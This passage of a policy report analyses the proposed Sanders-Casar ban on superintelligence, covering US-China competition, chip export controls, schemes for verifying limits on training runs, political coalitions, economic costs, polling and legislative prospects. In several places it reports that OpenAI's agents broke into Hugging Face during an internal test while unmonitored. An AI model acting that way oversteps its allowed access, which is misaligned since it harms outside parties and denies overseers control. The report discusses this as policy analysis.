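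The real American lead is probably larger, since OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far stronger than the ones they sell. Raschka also relied on benchmark scores, which can overstate a model's ability. Even a one-year lead would be much shorter than a three-year pause.

How long a ban would delay superintelligence depends more on how fast China could advance without American companies to follow than on the size of the American lead. Suppose American companies were two years from superintelligence and Chinese companies were six months behind them. If the Americans stopped and the Chinese kept up their pace, superintelligence would arrive in two and a half years, a delay of six months. If the Chinese slowed to half that pace, superintelligence would arrive in five years, a delay of three years.

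An American halt would probably slow Chinese AI development somewhat. Companies can improve a model cheaply through distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Kimi's maker, Moonshot AI, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If American models stopped improving, distillation could help Chinese companies catch up with them but not surpass them. But Chinese companies also do original research, and the Chinese government could respond to a halt by spending more.

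### Who controls the chips?

The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China, and the Netherlands has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines.

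Some chips get past these controls. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, which could reach the bill's threshold in under two months. That month Trump also said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

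China also makes its own chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C can perform roughly 8 × 10^14 operations a second, about four-fifths as many as an H100. If Chinese engineers could keep the chips running at 40 percent of that rate, about 12,500 chips would reach the bill's threshold in 29 days. Export controls could therefore make China's largest training runs slower and more expensive, but they could not realistically keep Chinese developers below the limit the bill would set for American ones.

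The sponsors' three means could also work against each other. China's government sees export controls as an attempt to hold the country back, so tightening them could make it less willing to sign an agreement. A president could instead offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, which would make them useful even if some restricted goods still reached China.

### Reagan, Gorbachev and going first

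Sanders answers the objection that other countries would keep building by calling for talks with China. He told Cappelletti that Reagan, an "arch-conservative", was smart enough to sit down with Gorbachev, a communist, and work out a nuclear treaty. "I think we can do that again now," he added.

The comparison with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty supports negotiating with a rival, even one the United States deeply distrusts. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, and their countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. But the United States had begun deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, partly to give the Soviet Union a reason to bargain, and the two sides then disarmed together under inspection. Sanders's bill would instead halt American development before talks had produced anything.

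Other Cold War leaders did go first, with mixed results. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not either. Less than two months later, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty banning such tests. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries. That helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history after signing it. When Gorbachev himself stopped nuclear testing in 1985, the United States kept testing, and he resumed in 1987.

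Kennedy's pledge is the most useful model for the sponsors because it was conditional. Congress could let the pause lapse if another country's developers passed a stated level and refused inspections. This would weaken the bill's promise to stop development until safety rules were ready, but it would give China a reason to hold back and answer much of the objection that other countries would pull ahead during a ban.

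### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Arms control depends on each side being able to catch the other cheating early enough to respond. During Xi's visit, Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspectors would have some of the advantages they have with nuclear weapons, because a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips from a few factories, along with a lot of electricity and cooling.

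AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make a ban harder to enforce. Weapons-grade uranium is radioactive and has few peaceful uses, whereas the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to run a legal one for customers. Other countries can detect the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test thousands of miles away, but a training run produces no comparable signal. Once a model is trained, a spy can copy it, which nobody can do with a warhead.

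Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect chips in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It would work roughly like this:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model parameters it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the parameters change but doesn't reveal them.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including its data and settings.
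3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and collect the fingerprints.
4. The developer shows that each fingerprint belongs to a declared run, and inspectors repeat short stretches of the training to confirm it.

The sample can be small. If 1 percent of a country's chips had done forbidden work, checking 300 at random would find at least one of them 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^300). This works only if inspectors know where all the chips are, so Shavit also proposes tracking them from the factory, but companies have already bought millions of chips that no international body tracks.

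*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to compensate for gaps like this, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programs that encourage whistleblowers. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once. The paper concludes that countries could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but much of the equipment still needs research and testing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement also makes verification central because the parties would not trust each other.

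Larger training runs are easier to detect. A month-long run at the bill's threshold would need only about 14 megawatts. Many ordinary factories use that much, so satellite images would probably not reveal the site. A run of 10^27 operations in the same time would take a million H100s and 1,400 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Inspectors could therefore enforce a high limit much more easily than the bill's. But as training methods improved, a country could do more with a small hidden site.

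Inspectors who could recognize a conventional pretraining run might miss reinforcement learning unless they could examine the software. Much of its computation goes into generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers, and a country could also spread the work over several sites.

Even if other countries could detect every violation, they might not have time to respond. Arms control experts use the term "breakout time" for how long a country needs to get a forbidden weapon after deciding to break an agreement. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb at a year or more. A country allowed to keep 100,000 H100s for lawful work could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. To give other countries time to react, an agreement would need to limit the number of chips in one place or require locks that let them run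 only approved work.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

At the Trump-Xi summit, the US and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to statements from both sides quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither agreement limits training or gives either country the right to inspect the other's data centers. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*,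 2026).

The United States and China used different terms for the subject of their planned dialogue. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The American statement uses that term, but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, refers only to artificial intelligence. If negotiators discussed banning superintelligence, they would first have to agree that the term didn't mean all AI.

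The incident channel could still prevent a crisis. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese bank in July instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the American government. A quick message could have explained what happened, if OpenAI had noticed the break-in and someone in Beijing had answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

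Earlier talks give more reason to doubt the dialogue. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, to discuss AI, and never held a second round. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they created no way to check compliance. On 11 November 2026, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue had begun.

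Xi may be easier to persuade than the race objection implies. During the summit he called publicly for AI to stay "under human control", Mills reports, while Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Since 2023, China has required many public chatbots to pass a government security review, though mainly to control their output. Opponents of a deal therefore can't assume China would refuse one, but none of this shows that Xi would give up superintelligence.

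### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to build a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

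The proposal is much milder than the Sanders and Casar bill, because it does not ask countries to ban superintelligence or pause training. The G20 includes the United States and China, so it is a useful place for Britain to raise the subject. But the group works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force. Its members also endorsed the September principles, reported by Forkast, against new AI regulators, so Burnham would be asking them to change direction within about a year.

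Burnham also favors the opposite order from Sanders, indicating that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). This order avoids falling behind competitors, but it lets the slowest government delay everyone else.

### What each kind of ban would prevent

If the United States acted alone, the law could stop American companies from building more dangerous systems at home, and so prevent failures like the one at OpenAI in July. Those companies have the strongest models, so stopping them would remove the most immediate danger. The law would not stop a Chinese company from building superintelligence later, or protect Americans from foreign models in the meantime. It would delay superintelligence by months or perhaps a few years, and the delay would be most useful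 if governments used it to negotiate.

A verified agreement between the United States and China would prevent much more. It would remove each country's main reason for racing and cover nearly all the developers close to the frontier. The two governments could also make it hard for companies elsewhere to get enough chips for the largest training runs. But they could not recall open-weight models people had already downloaded, and a small secret project might escape notice. Developers in Europe or the Gulf states could continue with the chips they had.

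Only a wider treaty that included the countries that make chips and those that host large data centers could close those gaps. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that such an agreement can work without being perfect. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The world has survived those exceptions because a country with nuclear weapons can usually be deterred from using them. If the sponsors are right that nobody could control a superintelligence, deterring the government that built it would not be enough, so a treaty would have to keep every country from building one.

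## Who supports the bill, who opposes it, and why?

The bill's declared supporters are individual employees of AI companies and outside experts. No leading AI company appears to have endorsed it. Its opponents include a technology think tank and libertarians. Many other people fear superintelligence but want a different law, and polls suggest a large part of the American public may agree with them.

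### The employees who endorsed it

Cappelletti reports that some current AI company employees supported the bill when Sanders and Casar introduced it. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, warned that superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Another, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thinks the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

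Cerón Uribe objects to gambling on superintelligence at all, an argument that could persuade even someone who expects it to turn out well. Scholz's argument depends on a much more pessimistic forecast. Scholz also called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", a weaker commitment than the bill's permanent prohibition.

Both men work in an industry whose employees could go to prison under the bill, so they had some reason to keep quiet. Their support doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

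### People who signed something else

It is easy to mistake the signers of two earlier statements for supporters of this bill.

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a one-sentence open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development and verifying that companies have done so. More than 1,290 employees signed, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. They included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

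The letter calls for the ability to slow down but doesn't commit anyone to using it. Its signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. That company's only declared goal is to build superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar's bill would ban.

The other statement is the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a prohibition that would last until scientists and the public were satisfied. Besides Bannon, Hinton and Bengio, its signers include the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, according to Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Prince Harry, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and former national security officials Mike Mullen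 and Susan Rice. All of them signed eleven months before the bill existed.

Hinton has a closer connection to Sanders. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026) listed him among the experts due to brief senators in September, though agreeing to explain the danger to them does not amount to endorsing a particular law.

### The AI companies

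Some AI companies have asked for regulation, and at least one has asked for the option to slow or pause development, but the statements below from Anthropic and OpenAI do not support a permanent ban. Before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. About a week after the announcement, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted to work with Congress on national safety rules because of "a new chapter in AI capabilities", Semafor reports.

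Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call. When the sponsors introduced the bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

A company has a good reason to prefer an international rule, because a domestic one would stop it while leaving its foreign competitors free to continue. But it gives up very little by asking for an international agreement when none is close. Its support would be more convincing if it also accepted some binding domestic rules in the meantime.

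The AI industry has spent money on both sides of the wider debate over regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes candidates who favor strict AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want more regulation. The bill is probably too strict for both OpenAI and Anthropic, because it would criminalize much of what they do.

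The main technology trade groups and national labor unions don't appear to have taken public positions on the bill. Unions have so far concentrated on how employers use AI. In 2023, for example, the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and won a contract that prevents studios from treating AI as a writer. The Sanders and Casar bill, as reported, doesn't regulate how employers use lawful systems. Construction unions also have a reason to be cautious about the bill, since their members build the data centers that advanced AI needs.

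### Critics who share the worry

Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he did not endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach". He may prefer the approach he had proposed in a 2 September op-ed, where he urged Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the race between their countries.

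Marcus supports an AI agency and thinks the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years. He objects to a permanent, unilateral ban "on all research into superhuman AI" and would prefer a conditional one. "All research" overstates what the bill forbids, because a scientist could presumably still publish a theory about superintelligence. However, many experiments would require a system with a banned trait.

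Marcus wrote on the day of the announcement, before the full text was available, and the proposal was already being distorted. His post reproduces a message on X which falsely claimed that the bill would pause "all AI development in the United States". That message had 309,000 views when Marcus copied it, while Sanders's own message had 111,000. Sanders's message called for an immediate global pause on advanced AI and did not mention a permanent ban, and Marcus had no objection to it.

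Representative Khanna offered an alternative from the left. His five-step plan included certification of new models, liability and criminal penalties for companies, and a new federal agency, according to Semafor. The plan would keep much of what Sanders and Casar want from the Department without requiring Congress to define superintelligence.

### What would the bill cost?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders have included Google and Microsoft, responded on 3 September, calling a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He also said that many of the worst risks "remain speculative" and that a ban would give China an advantage.

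Much medical AI would remain legal because the models are small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, helped win two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind trained it with about 3 × 10^21 operations, roughly one three-thousandth of the bill's threshold. In 2020, researchers at MIT found a new antibiotic, halicin, with a neural network trained on about 2,300 molecules. The pause would not affect this kind of work, but the precursor ban might cover drug-design models that can also design poisons.

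General-purpose models are harder to replace. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians who had an assistant built on GPT-4o made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without one, although patients' reported recovery did not differ significantly. GPT-4o is probably above the bill's threshold. During the pause, an American clinic could keep using such a model if the model had no banned trait, but would have to wait for a better one.

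ITIF is therefore right that the bill would delay some medical advances, but "banning advances in artificial intelligence" greatly overstates how broad the loss would be. A better objection would focus on the precursor ban, because hospitals could lose assistants they already use if courts interpreted the deception trait broadly.

The economic cost is very uncertain. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise annual productivity growth in the United States by about 1.5 percentage points over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over a whole decade. Suppose a three-year pause prevented all of the gain expected in those years. In an economy of $30 trillion, annual output at the end of the pause would be lower by:

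- about $1.4 trillion on the Goldman Sachs estimate (3 × 1.5 percent)
- about $60 billion on Acemoglu's (3 × 0.066 percent)

Acemoglu's estimate may be too low because he made it before AI agents could do a day's work on their own. But both calculations exaggerate the effect of the pause, since businesses could keep adopting existing models and most have barely started. Much of the loss would also be temporary if companies caught up afterward.

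ITIF counts higher productivity as a gain for American families, whereas Sanders expects owners to keep most of that gain and workers to lose their jobs. A pause would postpone both the extra output and the layoffs, but it would not change how the country divides the gains when development resumes, which is a task for tax and labor law.

Castro proposes to address the safety problem by continuing research, testing and security work alongside development. OpenAI was already taking that approach in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face and the company took days to connect them to the attack. The statement would be stronger if it proposed a way to make a company stop after such a failure.

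Opponents also have objections largely unrelated to cost. The magazine Reason, which argues that the bill would outlaw today's models, mocks the idea that saving humanity "naturally" requires a new cabinet department. Trump objects to what he sees as outside control of AI. Sanders told Cappelletti that Trump has "very little understanding" of the issue and that he worries mainly about the economic effects of a slowdown.

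### Does superintelligence distract from present harms?

Some critics think Congress should spend its time on the damage AI already does. Marcus complains that the proposal focuses on hypothetical risks and neglects current ones. He quotes the virologist Angela Rasmussen, who suggested that "we should ban banning things based on hypothetical risks".

The argument has a longer history on the left. In 2023, when a Future of Life Institute letter called for a pause on training more powerful AI systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI researchers replied that fears of powerful future systems distracted from exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Their objection to the letter also applies to much of what Sanders and Casar propose.

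The bill would do little about harms that come from small models. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a facial recognition program matched his driver's license photo to a shoplifter. Such programs need only a tiny fraction of the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. The original Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people have adapted to make fake nude pictures of real women, took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips to train. If the chips ran at 30 percent of capacity, that is about 5 × 10^22 operations, or one two-hundredth of the threshold.

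Sanders has addressed these problems elsewhere. When he and Representative Ocasio-Cortez announced their data center moratorium in March, she cited surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills as reasons for it, according to Sanders' office. The September bill leaves such matters to other legislation.

In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants news about AI's threat to humanity. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants were more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

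This is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence about Congress, where committees have limited time and a bill about superintelligence could displace one about facial recognition.

### Sanders, Bannon and the Pro-Human Assembly

The Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September brought together people who rarely appear together. Sanders and Casar spoke, and Bannon attended. Casar called for an end to the AI arms race and reminded the audience that "we all still inhabit this small planet" (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, 2026). He adapted the line from the June 1963 speech in which President Kennedy announced his conditional halt to nuclear tests.

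Progressives and right-wing populists can agree about AI because they distrust the same companies. Both expect a few very rich men to profit while workers lose their jobs, and neither wants those men to decide humanity's future. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) connects the American and British bills to another shared fear, that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control.

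This alliance has had some success in blocking legislation. In 2025, Bannon campaigned against a Republican plan to restrict state AI laws for up to ten years, which most Democrats also opposed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

Bannon could consistently support a ban on superintelligence but reject the parts of the Sanders and Casar bill that would enforce it. The bill would create a new department, and in 2017 he described one of the Trump administration's goals as the "deconstruction of the administrative state". Sanders also wants to negotiate with the Chinese government, and Bannon is one of its most hostile critics in American politics.

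Religious leaders, AI researchers and former military officers are concerned for different reasons. Their broad coalition shows that the issue is not confined to one party, but its members may support a one-sentence statement because it leaves out the details. Each definition, penalty and agency that Sanders and Casar added gave someone in the coalition a reason to withdraw support.

### What the public thinks

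Sanders wants the issue to feature in elections. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Pollsters don't appear to have asked Americans about this bill, but some have asked about preventing or delaying superintelligence.

In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, worked with YouGov to survey 1,118 Americans, and 63 percent said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and 64 percent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said AI companies had never asked humanity for permission: "We did – and they think it’s unacceptable"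 (Future of Life Institute).

The 64 percent figure combines people who want a conditional ban with people who want a permanent one. Transformer reports that 30 percent of Americans said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If that result comes from the same survey, about 34 percent would accept superhuman AI once developers had proved it safe. A large majority would then support some prohibition, but less than a third would clearly support a permanent one like the bill's.

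Other polls show general unease about AI. Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, cites a Quinnipiac survey in which 55 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good and 74 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. Someone who wants better privacy rules or protection for children would be in that 74 percent even if they had no opinion on superintelligence. People can also worry about AI's effect on the environment without having an opinion on superintelligence. In a 2026 survey by the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about that effect, up from 41 percent a year earlier.

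The wording of a poll question can change the result by more than the margin of error, which is about two percentage points for a random sample of 2,000 people. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg compared two ways of asking Americans about speeches against democracy. He found that 62 percent said the country should not "allow" them, but only 46 percent said it should "forbid" them, although the two are the same in practice. Pollsters might therefore find less support for prohibiting superintelligence if they ask whether Congress should "ban" it than if they ask whether Congress should "allow" companies to build it.

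Mentioning a drawback can also affect support, though it doesn't always reduce it. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. A poll on this bill would need to mention prison and a halt to development, which Gallup's question did not. Pollsters would also have to decide whether to name Sanders, since many people judge a proposal partly by who made it.

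Trump has since used "superintelligence" as a name for all AI, so some people asked about banning superintelligence may now think of the chatbot on their phone. A pollster could avoid this by describing the systems to be banned, but would then face the same problem as the bill, because support may depend on whether the description covers machines that could overthrow humanity or any model that can deceive someone.

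## Could the bill, or part of it, become law?

The bill itself almost certainly won't become law. It will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and even the large Democratic majorities elected in November would struggle to pass a permanent ban over President Trump's objections. Weaker versions of some of its provisions could realistically become law in 2027, especially compulsory audits and testing. Casar's new priority, a temporary limit on AI that improves AI, is less likely to pass.

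### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Ten weeks after its introduction, S. 5493 had made no visible progress. Press reports name only Sanders and Casar as sponsors and mention no hearing or vote. On 19 November, Reason was still linking to the version Sanders introduced, which suggests that no committee had approved the bill, since the government normally prints a new version when one does.

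Two related bills, S. 2938 and Sanders's data center moratorium, went to the Senate Commerce Committee. This bill could belong there too, or with the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which handles new departments. Republicans have chaired both committees since January 2025. The Commerce chairman, Ted Cruz, proposed in 2025 letting AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules, so he was unlikely to give a ban a hearing.

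Much milder bills had also stalled. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). In recent Congresses, only one or two percent of bills have become law, and those usually had support from both parties.

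### What the midterms changed

On 3 November, Democrats gained nine Senate seats. In January they will have 54, or 56 with the two independents who caucus with them, one of whom is Sanders. They will also have at least 260 of the 435 House seats. Trump remains president until January 2029.

If all 56 stayed together, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. Hashim (2026) expects that to be easier than before, because the defeat will embolden Republicans to go against Trump (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). But Trump could still veto the bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. If everyone voted, overriding the veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and about 30 House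 Republicans.

Democrats could avoid the filibuster by putting a measure in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate rules limit such bills to taxes and spending, so Democrats could use one to pay for more government AI testers but not to ban anything. They could also vote to abolish the filibuster, but the president could still veto a bill passed either way.

Democrats probably wouldn't agree with each other on this bill, though the arithmetic above assumes they would. Casar's Progressive Caucus had nearly 100 House members before the election, less than half the number needed to pass a bill. Democrats also won in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, and few politicians from those states will want to defend a Sanders bill that creates a federal department and sends engineers to prison.

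Control of the committees is a more certain gain. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) says it comes with the power to issue subpoenas. *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would issue so many subpoenas that they would need new forests. In August, Casar and dozens of other lawmakers asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security failures, and Casar complained that executives left most of the questions unanswered, according to Common Dreams. From January, a committee could compel them to answer.

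Sanders is in line to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. The committee wouldn't normally handle his bill, but as chairman he could question AI companies about jobs. He has got results that way before. In January 2024, when he was chairman, he opened an investigation into the price of asthma inhalers, and by the end of March three of the four companies involved had capped what patients pay at $35 a month.

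It is doubtful that voters gave Democrats a mandate on superintelligence. The technology journalist Casey Newton argues, according to Newsroom America's summary of his article, that anger at the administration's closeness to AI companies was a powerful theme of the campaign. Voters restricted or banned data centers in at least 38 jurisdictions. Hashim, who also wants strong AI laws, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The data center results fit his view, since people can vote against a data center over its noise or its effect on their electricity bills without having an opinion on superintelligence.

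### The rival bills

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would burden companies the least. Its voluntary guidelines would cover how organizations deploy AI agents. That makes the bill easy to support, but it would have done little about the July attack, which happened while OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test and the company wasn't running its own monitors.

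The Great American AI Act was the most ambitious attempt at a national framework. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft on 4 June. It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group also complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

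Seven weeks later, Obernolte took the provisions on frontier models out of the draft and introduced them separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would require developers to manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits, with duties that depend on the company's size. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

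Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones, is the main obstacle to a deal. AI companies want one set of rules, and many Republicans treat preemption as a condition of any federal regulation. Most Democrats won't give up working state laws for weak federal ones. The election strengthened their position, and Rijo (2026) writes in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upended Republican plans to override state laws on AI and privacy. Republicans still control both chambers until 3 January, but with 53 senators they would need seven others to end a filibuster of a last-minute attempt at preemption.

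The White House has wanted to preempt state AI laws without much federal regulation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to replace many of them. In mid-September 2026 he still opposed regulation, and Congress had no consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

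Democratic governors Gavin Newsom of California and Wes Moore of Maryland have both practical and political reasons to oppose a federal freeze like the one in the June draft. It could undo state rules such as the independent oversight that Newsom is trying to speed up, and Cappelletti counts both men among the possible 2028 presidential candidates who rushed out AI proposals in September.

### Casar's "skinny bill"

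Neither sponsor appears to have promised to reintroduce the full bill. Casar has instead started to promote a much smaller one. On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview that the podcast *Machine Gods* released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" that would halt such development "until we have better control on the situation". The quoted words are in an NPR transcript that Reason links to.

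That condition is a bigger change than the shorter length. The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban AI that accelerates research, which is one of its six precursor characteristics. Casar's new version would keep that ban but allow it to end, which brings him close to critics such as Marcus who wanted a conditional ban. The new version would presumably drop the other five characteristics and the general pause. It might also drop the new department, in which case an existing agency would have to enforce the ban.

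Before Casar proposed his ban, Representative Khanna announced on 29 September that he would introduce a broad AI bill with a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). The two representatives could easily combine their efforts.

Casar told the podcast that a skinny bill could "maybe even get Republican support". He has some reason to think so, because the bill would leave alone nearly every product that businesses and consumers use, and it could avoid creating a cabinet department. Josh Hawley, a Republican, has already sponsored S. 2938, which would require the government to study AI's ability to automate its own development. But according to Legisletter, that bill had not reached the Senate floor by June 2026, nine months after Hawley introduced it.

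Competition with China is also a bigger obstacle for this bill than for most. If AI can greatly speed up AI research, the country that uses it first could build a lead that others never close. A Republican who agrees with Trump that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" would be least willing to give up that capability. Casar needs Republicans who fear losing control of superintelligence more than they fear China having it first.

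### How could a law define recursive self-improvement?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. A Claude model that writes code for the next Claude is helping a company build a different model, not changing itself. A law that covered only systems that rewrite their own parameters would therefore miss most of what worries Casar.

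Congress could limit the share of a company's code that AI writes. That share is easy to measure, but Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems, so current practice would already far exceed any meaningful limit. The share is also the wrong thing to measure, because engineers can use AI to write nearly all their code while making every important decision themselves.

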